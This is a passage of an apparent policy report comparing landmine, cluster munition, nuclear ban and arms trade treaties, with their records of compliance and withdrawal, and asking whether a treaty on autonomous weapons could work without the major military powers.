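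The American delegation said it would continue its voluntary policy, which was to ban the use of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1% after 2018. The Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017. A party to the protocol could not have done so as easily, although the protocol's 12-year grace period would have allowed many of the same weapons until the mid-2020s.

Some members of the 2008 convention regretted the failure. Australia told the conference that the two instruments could have coexisted (Kimpton 2011, *Cluster Munitions Protocol*). Ireland took a middle position. According to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas 2012), it saw value in binding the states that could not yet accept a full ban, but only through a protocol compatible with the 2008 convention. The states disagreed about how a second, weaker rule would affect the first. It would do harm if it gave producers a respectable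 reason never to join the stricter treaty, but if they were never going to join anyway, even modest limits were a gain. Nobody could prove either prediction in 2011.

Support from the pivotal states was therefore not enough to get the protocol adopted. The opponents had little to lose by refusing because they already had a treaty they preferred. Sweden and Austria had no such alternative in 1995, when they accepted a laser protocol weaker than they wanted.

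### What the support added

Blanchard and Goussac's SIPRI report cites biological and chemical weapons as cases in which major powers decided to eliminate a category of weapon and got everyone else to join them. This account fits the events of 1969 to 1972 and, with some qualification, the chemical talks, but not lasers, where smaller states and campaigners won the United States over. The account also leaves open whether the powers' support restrained anyone. If, as Downs and colleagues suspected, states mostly accept rules that require them to give up little, low military value may explain both the support and the restraint.

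Some governments have supported limits on weapons they still wanted, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth describe early twentieth-century agreements to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. States held back at first, then abandoned the limits once these proved hard to observe in war. Scharre and Lamberth partly blame the rules, which allowed some uses and forbade others and so were harder to understand than "no gas". They also conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success.

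Armies have mostly given up gas although it is useful, so military value alone does not determine whether states keep a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth weigh a weapon's military value against its horror. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but states that have them consider them too useful to give up. Public revulsion clearly affected the American decision on lasers, and many societies already condemned poison in ancient times. But people can't be revolted by a weapons program they don't know about, and the Soviet public did not know about Biopreparat.

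The effect of verification is easier to isolate, because in 1989 and 1990 the same Soviet government was dealing with both chemical and biological weapons. It exchanged data on its chemical stocks with the United States and accepted visits, and Russia later destroyed those stocks in front of inspectors. Meanwhile, the Soviet government kept running a biological programme that no treaty body had the right to inspect. Both cases had great-power support, public disgust and the end of the Cold War, so inspection is probably a large part of the difference. But inspectors mostly check what governments declare, and Soviet chemists kept the Novichok programme out of the declarations. The chemical convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory, but no member had done so by the time the last declared stocks were destroyed.

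## What happened when the main military powers stayed out?

Since 1997, states have banned antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons in treaties that the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. Other large armies gave up their mines and cluster munitions, so the nuclear treaty is the only one of the three that no major holder of the banned weapon has joined.

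| Treaty | How states adopted it | Parties | Large holders that joined | Large holders outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Without a vote | 162 | Britain, France, Italy | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Without a vote | 112 | Britain, France, Germany | China, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 122 votes to 1 | 74 by December 2025 | None | All nine nuclear-armed states |

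### From Geneva to Ottawa

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person, soldier or civilian, steps on it or comes close. A CCW protocol had restricted these mines since 1980. When the parties met to strengthen it in 1995 and 1996, about 40 governments already wanted a total ban, but Russia, China, India and others did not, and the parties decided by consensus. The amended protocol of May 1996 let armies keep laying long-lasting mines inside fenced and marked areas. Mines laid elsewhere had to self-destruct, usually within 30 days.

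Canada invited governments that wanted stricter limits on landmines to a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996. On the last day, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked the governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban that had not yet been negotiated, which surprised even close allies. Austria drafted the treaty. Governments had to support the aim of a total ban to take part fully, and 97 signed a declaration supporting it in Brussels in June 1997.

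The final negotiations opened in Oslo on 1 September, under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle any point on which delegates could not agree. The United States had wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, but the members there could not agree even to start. In August the United States decided to go to Oslo after all.

### What the United States withdrew

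The American delegation brought five demands:

1. An exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines help to defend the border with North Korea.
2. A definition that would let the United States keep the antipersonnel mines it scatters together with antivehicle mines, to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them.
3. Entry into force only after 60 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and most past producers and users. Failing that, states could delay compliance for nine years.
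4. Stronger verification.
5. A right to withdraw when a state's supreme national interests were at stake, even during a war.

The Americans had a reasonable complaint about the definition, because the draft let their allies keep antivehicle mines fitted with devices that explode if someone tampers with them. But the third demand would have let China or Russia hold up a treaty that neither was helping to negotiate. Together, the demands would have let the largest military power use mines where it most wanted them.

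Few delegations supported the American package. The chair, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, gave the Americans an extra day to find support, but they withdrew their proposals on 17 September. President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. Delegates adopted the treaty the next day without any of the exceptions the Americans had sought, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December.

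This withdrawal, which SIPRI's report counts as passive support, made the treaty easier to adopt, mainly because American allies did not have to vote publicly on each US demand. Some might have sided with Washington in those votes and then hesitated to sign. But the effect was modest, because the United States had no veto under Oslo's voting rules and dropped its proposals after failing to win support for them. The treaty would probably have passed anyway, perhaps with fewer signatures.

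### Britain changes its mind in Dublin

The cluster munitions treaty also began with a failure in the CCW. The UN estimated that Israel had fired up to four million submunitions into southern Lebanon during the 2006 war. That November the CCW parties would not agree to negotiate on the weapon, and Norway offered to host talks outside the convention. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed away when negotiators met in Dublin in May 2008 to finish the text.

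Britain took part but wanted to keep two weapons, an artillery shell with M85 submunitions and a helicopter rocket. It argued that they were reliable. The M85 has a self-destruct device, and official tests suggested that very few would fail to explode. But researchers who examined Israeli M85s in Lebanon put the failure rate at around 10%. Several retired British commanders also called publicly for a ban. On 28 May Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up both weapons, and more than 100 states adopted the treaty two days later.

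Germany, Japan and other countries with stockpiles had also been seeking exceptions or long delays, and Britain's decision made those requests harder to defend. Several governments were already changing their positions that week, and France had announced days earlier that it would retire the rockets that made up most of its stock. Britain's change of policy was probably the most influential of these changes.

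The decision also led Britain to destroy nearly 39 million submunitions and Germany about 63 million. Together that is more than half of the 179 million that all members have destroyed, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest annual report on the treaty. Without those two countries, the convention would have been much closer to an agreement among states with no stockpiles to destroy.

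### What Britain and its allies got in return

The adopted text met several of the allies' concerns. Its definition leaves out munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can disable itself. France and Germany kept artillery shells of this kind. These shells search for a vehicle and strike it without further human involvement, so they would probably count as autonomous weapons.

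Article 21 lets members fight alongside states that still use cluster munitions, as Britain does with the United States. A member may not use the weapons itself, or ask an ally to use them when the member alone controls the choice of munitions. It must also try to discourage non-members from using them. The United States did not attend the Dublin talks, but it influenced the text by warning its allies beforehand that a strict ban on assistance would endanger military cooperation.

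Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions probably made it possible for many NATO members to join. Its drawback became clearer in the war in Ukraine, when American cluster munitions reportedly crossed Germany, a member of the treaty, on their way to the front. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress about a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 more from Türkiye through private companies, including one from Bulgaria, which is also a member. Human Rights Watch and some members read the treaty as forbidding such help, but other governments read Article 21 more loosely.

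### A nuclear ban that no nuclear power supports

Campaigners for a nuclear ban followed much the same route. After three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, held in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, the General Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations, by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions. None of the nuclear-armed states attended the negotiations. North Korea had voted for them in the First Committee two months earlier, another sign that a yes vote there can commit a state to little.

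The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, cast the single vote against the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend to ever join. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states, and it entered into force in January 2021.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and hosting another country's. Nearly all its members had already promised not to acquire them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the new prohibitions would mainly constrain states that have not joined. There is no sign that the treaty has reduced any arsenal. China's grew from roughly 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. Pressure from powers outside the treaty has also kept some governments from joining. Sweden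 voted for the text in 2017 but declined to sign in 2019, after American warnings about military cooperation.

No nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has backed it as Britain backed the cluster munitions ban in Dublin. Supporters can fairly answer that stigma takes time to build and that a few pension funds and banks now avoid nuclear weapons makers.

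### What happened to landmines

The best evidence on the mine ban comes from the annual *Landmine Monitor*, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) publishes. The campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for promoting the treaty and wants it to succeed, but it reports bad news as well as good. The comparison below uses ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) and summaries of the 2026 edition.

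| Measure | Before the treaty or in its early years | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | More than 50 states at some time | 15 non-members that produce mines or keep the option |
| Trade between states | Widespread | None documented from 1999 until the United States supplied Ukraine in 2024 |
| Stocks held by members | Tens of millions | More than 55 million destroyed |
| Stocks held by non-members | About 160 million in 1999 | Perhaps under 50 million |
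| Recorded casualties | 8,807 in 1999 | 6,929 in 2025 |

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have mostly complied with it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 157 of the 162 report that they hold no stocks. Greece and Ukraine are years past their deadlines for destroying theirs. Only a few cases have raised serious doubts about whether members have used mines. Yemen's forces laid mines in 2011, and in July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new ones along their disputed border. Thailand requested an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty allows, and Cambodia replied that the mines were old. An independent expert who studied photographs thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

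Thailand, which has never joined the cluster munitions treaty, fired cluster munitions into Cambodia in the same conflict. This is consistent with the idea that treaty membership affects how states fight, though one army's conduct is weak evidence.

Most of the apparent fall in non-members' mine stocks could come from a single revision to China's figure. The campaign used to put China's stockpile at 110 million mines, but in 2014 China told it that the number was below five million, without making clear how it had counted. Non-members have also destroyed old mines, but armies scrap expired ammunition with or without a treaty.

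Casualty figures are harder still to interpret. Article 36's *Fifteen years after the landmine ban the number of new casualties halves* gives the usual pre-ban estimate as 26,000 a year, but later figures are counts of recorded cases, so comparing the two exaggerates the improvement. Recorded casualties fell to 3,308 in 2013, the lowest since records began, as Landmine Monitor (2014) reported. That was about nine a day, down from 25 a day in 1999, even though recording had improved. By 2018 the number had risen to 6,897. Improvised devices, many of them laid by armed groups that cannot join the treaty, caused more than half of those casualties, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by SpaceWar. Since 1999, about 70 such groups have promised not to use mines.

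The counts also include people injured by antivehicle mines and unexploded shells, which the treaty does not ban. In 2025 Myanmar and Syria, both non-members, accounted for half of all recorded casualties. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) links Syria's increase to refugees returning to contaminated land, so some of the harm comes from weapons laid years ago. The annual total is therefore a poor measure of how well the treaty restrained anyone that year.

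### What happened to cluster munitions

Members of the 2008 convention have an even better record. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since the convention was adopted. Members have also destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Before the treaty, at least 15 countries had supplied more than 50 types of cluster munition to at least 60 others. Handicap International's summary reports no known transfers by members since 2010, except for permitted purposes such as training and destruction.

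Eighteen states outside the ban still produce cluster munitions or keep the right to, and there was evidence of new production in nine of them over the past year. They include Poland and Romania, which belong to NATO. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all non-members, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A researcher told The National that allegations of Israeli and US use in Iran remain unverified (*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026).

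Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240% more than the year before, according to *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), a news release from the mine-clearance charity MAG. Of these casualties, 927 were in Ukraine. Unlike landmine casualties, they came mainly from new attacks (946 of the 1,063), so they are a better measure of current conduct. None of those attacks took place in a member state.

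Some countries voice support for the Convention on Cluster Munitions without joining it. According to an official background paper from the Convention (2026), 20 non-members have voted for the annual General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty every year since 2021. The United States abstained for years, then voted against the resolution for the first time in December 2025. Russia cast the only other no vote.

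### American restraint and its reversals

The United States is the main test of whether a ban can influence states outside it, because it has the means to ignore either treaty and publishes enough for outsiders to track what it does. Its policy on antipersonnel mines has changed with almost every president.

| Year | American decision |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress halts exports |
| 1997 | Clinton refuses to sign, but plans to stop using the mines outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006 |
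| 2004 | Bush abandons that plan and keeps mines that destroy themselves |
| 2014 | Obama ends production and limits use to Korea |
| 2020 | Trump lifts the limits |
| 2022 | Biden restores them |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump lifts the limits again |

American forces used antipersonnel mines only once in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. They may have returned to mine warfare in March 2026. Open-source researchers found signs that American aircraft had scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The White House would not comment. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover antivehicle mines, but the American system in question, Gator, normally scatters antipersonnel mines with them.

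Cluster munitions followed a similar course. The United States used them heavily in Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, but its only known use since was in Yemen in 2009. Congress restricted exports of the less reliable types in late 2007, during the Norwegian talks, and the last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. From July 2023 the Biden administration sent them to Ukraine at least seven times, under a presidential waiver of the export limits. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year contract to buy new ones from Israel. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them.

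The treaties' influence on American policy therefore lasted only while presidents were willing to accept it. Membership would have made each reversal harder. A president who wanted to send mines to Ukraine would first have had to leave the treaty, which requires six months' notice.

### Bower's argument

Adam Bower, a political scientist, makes the fullest case for going ahead without the major powers in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the mine ban and of the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. He argues, against the common view, that international rules do not depend on the strongest states to create and enforce them. In his account, a treaty gives a norm precise wording, legal status and regular meetings where states discuss who has complied. As members follow and cite the rule, other governments change their view of what conduct is acceptable. Powerful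 states outside the treaty then face criticism if they ignore the rule, and some adjust their policy or at least refer to the rule when explaining their conduct.

Bower finds that states outside the mine ban have changed their behaviour unevenly and incompletely, which fits the record well. At least nine of them, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, have at some point formally halted mine exports. States that abstain on the annual resolution supporting the ban, such as India and South Korea, usually say that they share its humanitarian aims but have particular security needs. More than a dozen countries, including Finland, Nigeria and Türkiye, voted for the resolution for years before joining the ban.

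### Doubts about cause and effect

The timing is a problem for Bower's argument. Congress halted mine exports five years before the treaty existed, and American forces had stopped using the mines a year earlier. The public campaign against landmines may have caused both the treaty and the restraint of states outside it. Supporters could plausibly reply that campaigners needed the prospect of a treaty to keep up the pressure, but then the treaty's own effect is almost impossible to isolate.

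Countries outside the treaty may also have held back because they had little need of mines. After 1991 the United States mostly fought weaker opponents, and mines would have hindered its own fast-moving troops. By contrast, when India feared a war with Pakistan in December 2001, it laid an estimated two million mines along the border, nearly three years after the treaty took effect. Russia has used mines on a huge scale since 2022. Neither country had joined the treaty, and under pressure both behaved much as they might have without it.

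Casualties may also have fallen because wars ended in Angola, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique, and because donors paid for clearance. The United States never joined the treaty but is among the largest donors, so its funding may explain part of the decline that the treaty's supporters credit to the ban.

These objections are weakest on trade. There were many wars between 1999 and 2024, and several non-members held millions of mines, yet researchers never conclusively documented a sale from one state to another. Demand was lower because armed groups can make mines themselves, and secret sales may have escaped notice. Iran said it stopped exports in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later found Iranian mines dated after that year. Still, governments gave up a trade that was lawful and once common, and the simplest explanation is the stigma that the campaign and treaty created.

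Whatever its influence on outsiders, the treaty changed what some members did. Finland, which regarded mines as important to defending its long border with Russia, stayed out until 2012 and then destroyed about a million of them. As late as 2022, its armed forces reported that they had adapted and did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. Finland's decision doesn't fit very well with Downs and colleagues' suspicion that states join only treaties that ask little of them.

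### The treaties under strain

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested the bans because it was where a major power outside them used the weapons most. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story on the latest monitor report, attributes the resulting contamination to the most extensive use of mines in decades. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Russian forces also adapted commercial drones to scatter mines around the city of Kherson, killing dozens of civilians and injuring hundreds.

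The six current NATO members that share a land border with Russia all belonged to the mine ban before the war: Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Poland. All except Norway have now left, the first states to do so. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention, which the other four that left the mine ban never joined.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect | Plans |
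|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Keeps the option open |
| Estonia | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | To acquire stocks |
| Latvia | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | To develop or acquire mines |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | To develop or acquire mines |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million mines, from 2028 |
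| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million mines |

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the mine ban because security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated". They wanted their armies to have "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but needed to prepare for a changing threat. Lithuania gave similar reasons for leaving the cluster munitions convention, including Russia's use of those weapons in Ukraine.

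In January 2024, however, Latvia's armed forces had assessed the question and advised against leaving the landmine treaty. Their commander said that there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". That December, Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that his forces saw no current need to withdraw. The campaign against landmines naturally stresses these statements, and generals can change their minds, as an unpublished Finnish government review may have found. But the statements suggest that the decisions to withdraw had at least as much to do with politics and reassurance as with an urgent need for the weapon.

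Poland's plans are the most serious because they could restart a European landmine industry. Its officials have raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Exports would undo part of the treaty's clearest success. South Korea is exploring a new artillery-delivered mine that could enter mass production in 2030 or 2031, and India began receiving a new domestic type in 2021.

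So far, only Russia's neighbours have withdrawn from the mine ban. Lebanon joined in May 2026 despite the fighting on its territory, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025. At least 22 members publicly expressed regret over the departures, but the campaign calls the reaction of other governments "relatively muted". The three new members, none of which has a large army, do not offset the loss of five states that expect to need mines.

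### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw from the mine ban treaty as its neighbours did, because a state that is at war when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it instead told the United Nations that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the end of its war with Russia. The treaty has no provision for suspension and forbids reservations.

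Ukraine relies on a general rule of treaty law that a fundamental change of circumstances can justify suspending a treaty. It argues that when it joined, it was relying on promises Russia, Britain and the United States made in 1994 not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion destroyed that assumption. ICBL-CMC responds in its report that the ban applies "under any circumstances", which plainly includes a war that someone else started, and that states knew this when they joined. This legal objection is strong, because a rule on conduct in war would mean little if a state could suspend it on being attacked. Several members have sent formal objections to the United Nations, but neither they nor ICBL-CMC can make Ukraine comply.

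In 1997 the United States asked for a right to leave the treaty during a war, and Ukraine now needs similar wording. If the other delegations had agreed, Ukraine could have left lawfully, and so could any future member when the ban mattered most.

Ukraine was already in breach of the Mine Ban Treaty before it announced that it was suspending the treaty. It still held more than 3.3 million Soviet-era mines that it should have destroyed by 2010, and it accepted American antipersonnel mines in late 2024. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern about those transfers. Ukrainian volunteers had meanwhile raised money online to 3D-print parts for 10,000 small mines that drones would drop. One group said its mines had no self-destruct mechanism. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has produced and used such weapons, so a treaty member can make a banned weapon in workshops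 much as an armed group does.

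## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons work without the pivotal states?

Supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without Russia or the United States, as earlier coalitions did on landmines and cluster munitions. Whether it would change what armies do depends on how a treaty can influence states that never join it, and on how closely autonomous weapons resemble the weapons that states have banned before.

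### The case for going ahead

In *Code and Conflict*, Minor (2025), who advises the campaign group Article 36, argues that legal rules would reduce risks and protect civilians even if some states stayed out. She expects a treaty to set a standard for judging every army, including those of non-members. But she thinks it would need wide support, including from as many as possible of the states that are developing autonomy themselves but see some value in common rules. Such states include Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

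In *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Alexander Kmentt, Austria's head of disarmament, criticizes governments that will not accept the proposed bans until their rivals do. He argues that the bans cover weapons nobody could use in accordance with IHL, so a government that waits is tolerating weapons it believes to be unlawful. Kmentt calls reliance on universal agreement "disingenuous" because it lets states look committed to diplomacy while blaming others for the lack of progress. He adds that clear rules would guide commanders and companies.

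Kmentt's argument is persuasive for weapons that are already illegal, since a law-abiding army loses nothing by renouncing them even if other states don't. It is much less persuasive for the ban that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots most want, on AWS that target people. Some of those weapons might be lawful, so a government that gave them up while Russia kept them could lose a real advantage.

Minor also hopes that shared rules would make two armies less likely to misread each other's fast-moving machines and start a fight neither wanted. A treaty would give its members some protection against such fights with each other. But the rivals most likely to clash by accident include the United States and China, and a treaty that neither had joined would do little to prevent a clash between them.

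### How a treaty could reach non-members

Human Rights Watch proposed an independent process in December 2021, after that year's CCW review conference failed to open negotiations. Its case, like the ICRC's, rests on the belief that weapons treaties also influence the armies of states that don't join. Treaties could do this through stigma, allied operations, suppliers and investors, or later accession.

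Stigma makes a weapon embarrassing to use, sell or defend, and probably explains much of the collapse of the open trade in mines. But stigma works only when someone can be blamed. With AWS, a journalist or investigator would first have to show that the software chose the target, which is rarely possible from the wreckage of a drone.

Allies can restrict one another more directly. After Italy, Norway and Spain joined the mine ban, the United States removed its antipersonnel mines from their territory. Germany and Japan let American mines stay, arguing that the mines were not under their control. The effect of an AWS treaty would similarly depend on how strictly host countries read it. They might also insist that a person approve each target in joint operations, which would give American forces a practical reason to keep a human-approval setting in their software. Changing a setting is easier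 than replacing a weapon, but harder for an ally to check.

Companies and investors respond to treaties too. About ten countries, including Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, forbid investment in makers of cluster munitions, and Norway's state pension fund dropped the American manufacturer Textron because it made them. But when Textron stopped production in 2016, it blamed the difficulty of getting US government approval for foreign sales, so it is unclear how much investors influenced the decision.

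An AWS treaty would at least bind weapons makers in member states. If Germany joined, the treaty would cover Helsing, a German company that supplies attack drones to Ukraine. Controlling parts would be much harder, because AWS can use the same cameras, chips and image-recognition software as cars and phones. Minor also describes growing enthusiasm among investors for military technology, and companies that have scrapped their own limits on military use of their AI.

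A treaty can also gain members years after its adoption, when governments or circumstances change. Finland joined the mine ban this way but has since left.

Allied pressure looks the most promising of the four, because many of the countries that Minor hopes to recruit are American allies. It would have very little effect on Russia, which has few allies likely to join.

### The case for keeping the main powers in

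Some of the officials SIPRI interviewed doubted that an agreement without the likely users of autonomous weapons would have much impact, and feared that others would dismiss a treaty by a small group as political or exclusionary. A few favoured the approach that led to the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, but several were uneasy about it because they thought states had drafted that treaty hastily and that it did not serve the interests of a number of governments, including some without nuclear weapons.

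States negotiated the nuclear ban at UN headquarters under a General Assembly mandate, not outside the UN as the report says. The ban's critics object that it went ahead without the states that have nuclear weapons, which the UN venue did not prevent. Their objection would apply equally to an AWS treaty that the Assembly sponsored.

The comparison with the nuclear ban is probably too pessimistic. Most NATO members opposed opening the nuclear negotiations, but only five states voted against the First Committee's call for negotiations on AWS. Britain and France, which will not give up nuclear weapons, were willing to negotiate on AWS. An AWS treaty could therefore include some major military powers from the start, provided they did not lose interest once the text became binding.

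*Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, is more pessimistic. It argues that major powers generally do not give up important weapons for which they have no substitute, and that AWS will probably do things nothing else can. Smaller powers will not give them up either if they fear that their rivals won't. The article proposes limiting the spread of AWS and agreeing on a norm for their use, roughly as states did with nuclear weapons. That might work for expensive systems that few countries can build, but it would do little about drones assembled from commercial parts.

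Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is easier when only a few states have to take part, and that AI is spreading so widely that many would have to. They also say it matters which states take part, and they quote Crootof, the law professor who studied the laser ban, as saying that a ban is hard to call successful if the states that make or use the weapon have not ratified it. But they consider partial agreements worthwhile if these reduce harm, so they are not arguing for doing nothing until every state agrees.

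Waiting for the main powers makes sense only if they might change their minds. The United States has recently moved further from a treaty, and President Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 National Security Strategy, according to CIGI. But American policy could change again, as it has on mines, and the next president takes office in January 2029, just after the Geneva group's mandate runs out. A government that wanted the United States in the treaty could reasonably ask to wait a few more months. The case for waiting for Russia is weaker, because there is less reason to expect its position to change.

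### Mines, lasers and autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons differ from landmines, which campaigners often cite to show that a treaty can work without the major powers, and from blinding lasers, which they often cite to show that states can ban a weapon before it spreads.

| Feature | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest for mobile armies, higher on long borders | Low, since dazzling does much the same job | High and probably rising |
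| Can outsiders detect use? | Usually | Probably, from eye injuries | Rarely |
| Civilian versions of the technology | Hardly any | Many lasers, but none built to blind | Cameras, chips and software |
| Victims when states negotiated | Thousands a year | Almost none, but a familiar injury | Few or none confirmed |
| Spread when states negotiated | Already worldwide | Prototypes and first offers for sale | Fast, partly through software updates |

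The biggest difference between AWS and mines is their military value. According to Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), AWS can work where jamming has cut the link to the operator, they can make up for a shortage of soldiers, and they are cheap enough for an army to lose. Opinions of a weapon can change, as they did with mines, which most armies regarded as ordinary and useful until the 1990s. Campaigners changed that with figures from field hospitals, photographs of amputees and studies that questioned how much mines affected the outcome of wars. But armies could judge those studies against decades of experience with mines, while they are still finding out what AWS can do.

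Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. A drone strike leaves the same wounds whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Some of SIPRI's interviewees thought that progress would come only after a high-profile disaster, as the cluster munitions ban followed the 2006 war in Lebanon. Even then, investigators would have to prove that the weapon had acted autonomously. Some scholars therefore advise campaigners to talk less about indiscriminate attacks, which better software might reduce, and more about the indignity of letting a machine decide whom to kill. That argument would still apply if the technology improved, but it may not persuade defence ministries.

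The same drone may operate autonomously one day and not the next, which makes it harder to draw a line that soldiers and the public can recognise. One solution is to require human control over every weapon instead of banning a category. Each government could apply such a rule through its own training and purchasing, whether or not others did the same. But Scharre and Lamberth found that simple rules hold up best in war, and "enough human control" is not simple. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be clearer, which may be one reason to prefer it despite its military drawbacks.

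### Can anyone check?

Inspectors could examine a drone's software, but Scharre and Lamberth warn that its owner could change the software after they left. They suggest that states could instead regulate behaviour that others can see, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels, or restrict features that are hard to hide or alter. A ban on all small armed drones, for example, would remove the need to know which ones were autonomous. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, whether or not each one carried a nuclear warhead. But it is hard to imagine Ukraine or Russia giving up the drones they both now depend on.

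Later research has not solved the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to check rules on large-scale AI development, which takes a great deal of computing power. These methods would probably miss the software in a small drone, which can run on a cheap chip. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that limits on the most powerful systems have better prospects than arms control for AI in general, which is harder because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable.

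The difficulty of verifying compliance is often used as an argument for caution about a treaty without the major powers, but it applies at least as strongly to a treaty with them. If Russia and the United States both joined, neither could easily tell whether the other was complying, and each would have reason to suspect the worst. Poor verification therefore lowers the value of their signatures, which are the hardest to get. Britain, Belgium and New Zealand would have less trouble trusting one another.

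Timing also matters. In May 2025, Minor judged that armies were not yet widely using the new generation of AWS. About a year later, Blanchard wrote that autonomous weapons were causing casualties every day in Ukraine, though pilots may have chosen the targets for some of those drones. In November, the UN human rights office warned that AWS that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, according to Anews. Although a ban could not stop these groups from building their own AWS, it could stop member states from selling them better ones.

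### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, shows how states can get around a veto without leaving the UN. The General Assembly began the process in 2006, with the United States casting the only vote against. In 2009 the Obama administration agreed to take part, on condition that the negotiating conference decide by consensus. That conference ran out of time in July 2012, when the United States, Russia and others asked for more time. A second conference produced a text in March 2013, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it on the last day.

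Supporters had prepared for the conference to fail. The Assembly had asked the conference's president to report back as soon as it ended, so they could put the finished text to a vote at once. On 2 April, five days after the conference failed, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. It needed 50 ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 24 December 2014.

| State | Vote in April 2013 | What it did later |
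|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Germany | Yes | Ratified in 2014 |
| United States | Yes | Signed in 2013, never ratified, renounced its signature in 2019 |
| Israel | Yes | Signed in 2014, never ratified |
| China | Abstained | Joined in 2020 |
| India | Abstained | Stayed out |
| Russia | Abstained | Stayed out |

The American record suggests that softening a text may not win over a pivotal state. Washington had said that it would not accept a duty to report on or trace ammunition. Other governments left that duty out of the treaty, but the United States still never joined. They may still have benefited from its vote in favour, which made it easier for American allies to sign.

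China's accession is the more encouraging case. In 2013 it objected to adopting an arms control treaty by majority vote, but it joined the treaty seven years later. President Trump had announced in 2019 that the United States was abandoning the treaty, so joining was an easy way for China to look more cooperative than the United States. China might do the same with an AWS treaty, especially one that used its narrow definition of the weapons. It would then be easier to get China to join than to get it to change which weapons it builds.

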